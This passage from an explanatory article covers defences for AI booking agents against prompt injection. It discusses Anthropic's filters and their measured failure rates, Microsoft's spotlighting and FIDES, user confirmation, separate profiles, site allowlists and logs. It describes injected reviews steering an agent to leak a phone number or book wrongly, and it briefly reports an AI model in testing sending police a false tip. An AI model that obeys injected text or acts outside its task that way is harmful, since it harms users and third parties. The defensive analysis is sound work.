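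Software can check a protocol message much more easily than a screen. The agent's software can compare `"party_size": 4` with the user's request before sending it, and can keep the whole booking as one short record, whereas checking a browsing session could mean going through 15 screenshots. Agent operators can also show the user a readable version of the message, such as "Table for 4, Friday 4 December, 7.30 pm", before the call goes out. The user then sees less of the process than on a web page but gets a clear view of the booking itself.

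### The defences and how well they work

The best-measured defences are automatic filters. In Anthropic's products, one filter flags text from a tool or page that looks like an injected instruction, and another blocks actions that look dangerous. An attack has to get past both, so if each missed one attack in ten and their misses were unrelated, only one in a hundred would succeed. Their misses probably overlap, but in the browser test the two filters together stopped all 29 attacks that had succeeded without them. In the harder coding test, attackers got past the filter on incoming text and succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios.

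Microsoft also uses several layers of defense, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. One, called spotlighting, marks untrusted text so the model can tell it apart from instructions. Another, FIDES, tracks where each piece of information came from and can block an action that depends on an untrusted source. Structured messages suit this approach better than screenshots because software can label a review and a table time separately when they arrive in different fields.

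Asking the user to confirm is the most common protection for purchases and other actions that are hard to undo. Google's sample instructions for page browsing and WebMCP's `consequentialHint` both provide for it. Claude's browser extension has a mode where the user first approves a plan and the agent works within it, stopping for certain high-risk actions or anything outside the plan.

Much less is known about how well user approval works, because the attack tests measure models and filters but not the person who has to press "approve". The agent stopped for the user three times during the restaurant booking, so someone who gives it ten such errands a day would be interrupted 30 times and might soon approve requests without reading them. Approving a plan in advance reduces the interruptions, but the user then agrees before the agent has read the page that might mislead it. The confirmation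 request should also come from ordinary software rather than the agent, as it does in AP2, since a manipulated agent could describe a table for four while booking something else.

Separate logins limit the damage when other defences fail. A user can give the agent its own browser profile, with no saved cards and no access to email or a bank. An attacker who fools the agent will then find very little in the profile, although the agent is no harder to fool. But the agent can't use the loyalty points or past orders in the user's main account unless the user logs in to that account too.

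An operator can also restrict an agent to certain websites. If the agent can open only the restaurant's site, a malicious review can't make it send the user's telephone number to an address the attacker controls, though the review could still make it book the wrong night. The operator has to check where each address finally leads, since a URL shortener on the approved list could redirect the agent to any site.

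Logs help people find and undo mistakes, though they don't prevent them. The police had the false tip in their records from July, but they didn't know an AI model had sent it until Anthropic told them. A signed agent identity would have let them search for tips from Claude. With a protocol, Anthropic could also have set an alert for every call that submitted information to an outside organisation. On a web page, that submission is one click among many, and software has to work out which clicks submit information.

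After its October review, Anthropic chose a blunter remedy. It changed its training to reduce such behaviour and, as Rijo reported, cut off web access in all its internal tests. That prevents another false tip during testing, but an agent that books tables for real customers needs outside access to do its job.
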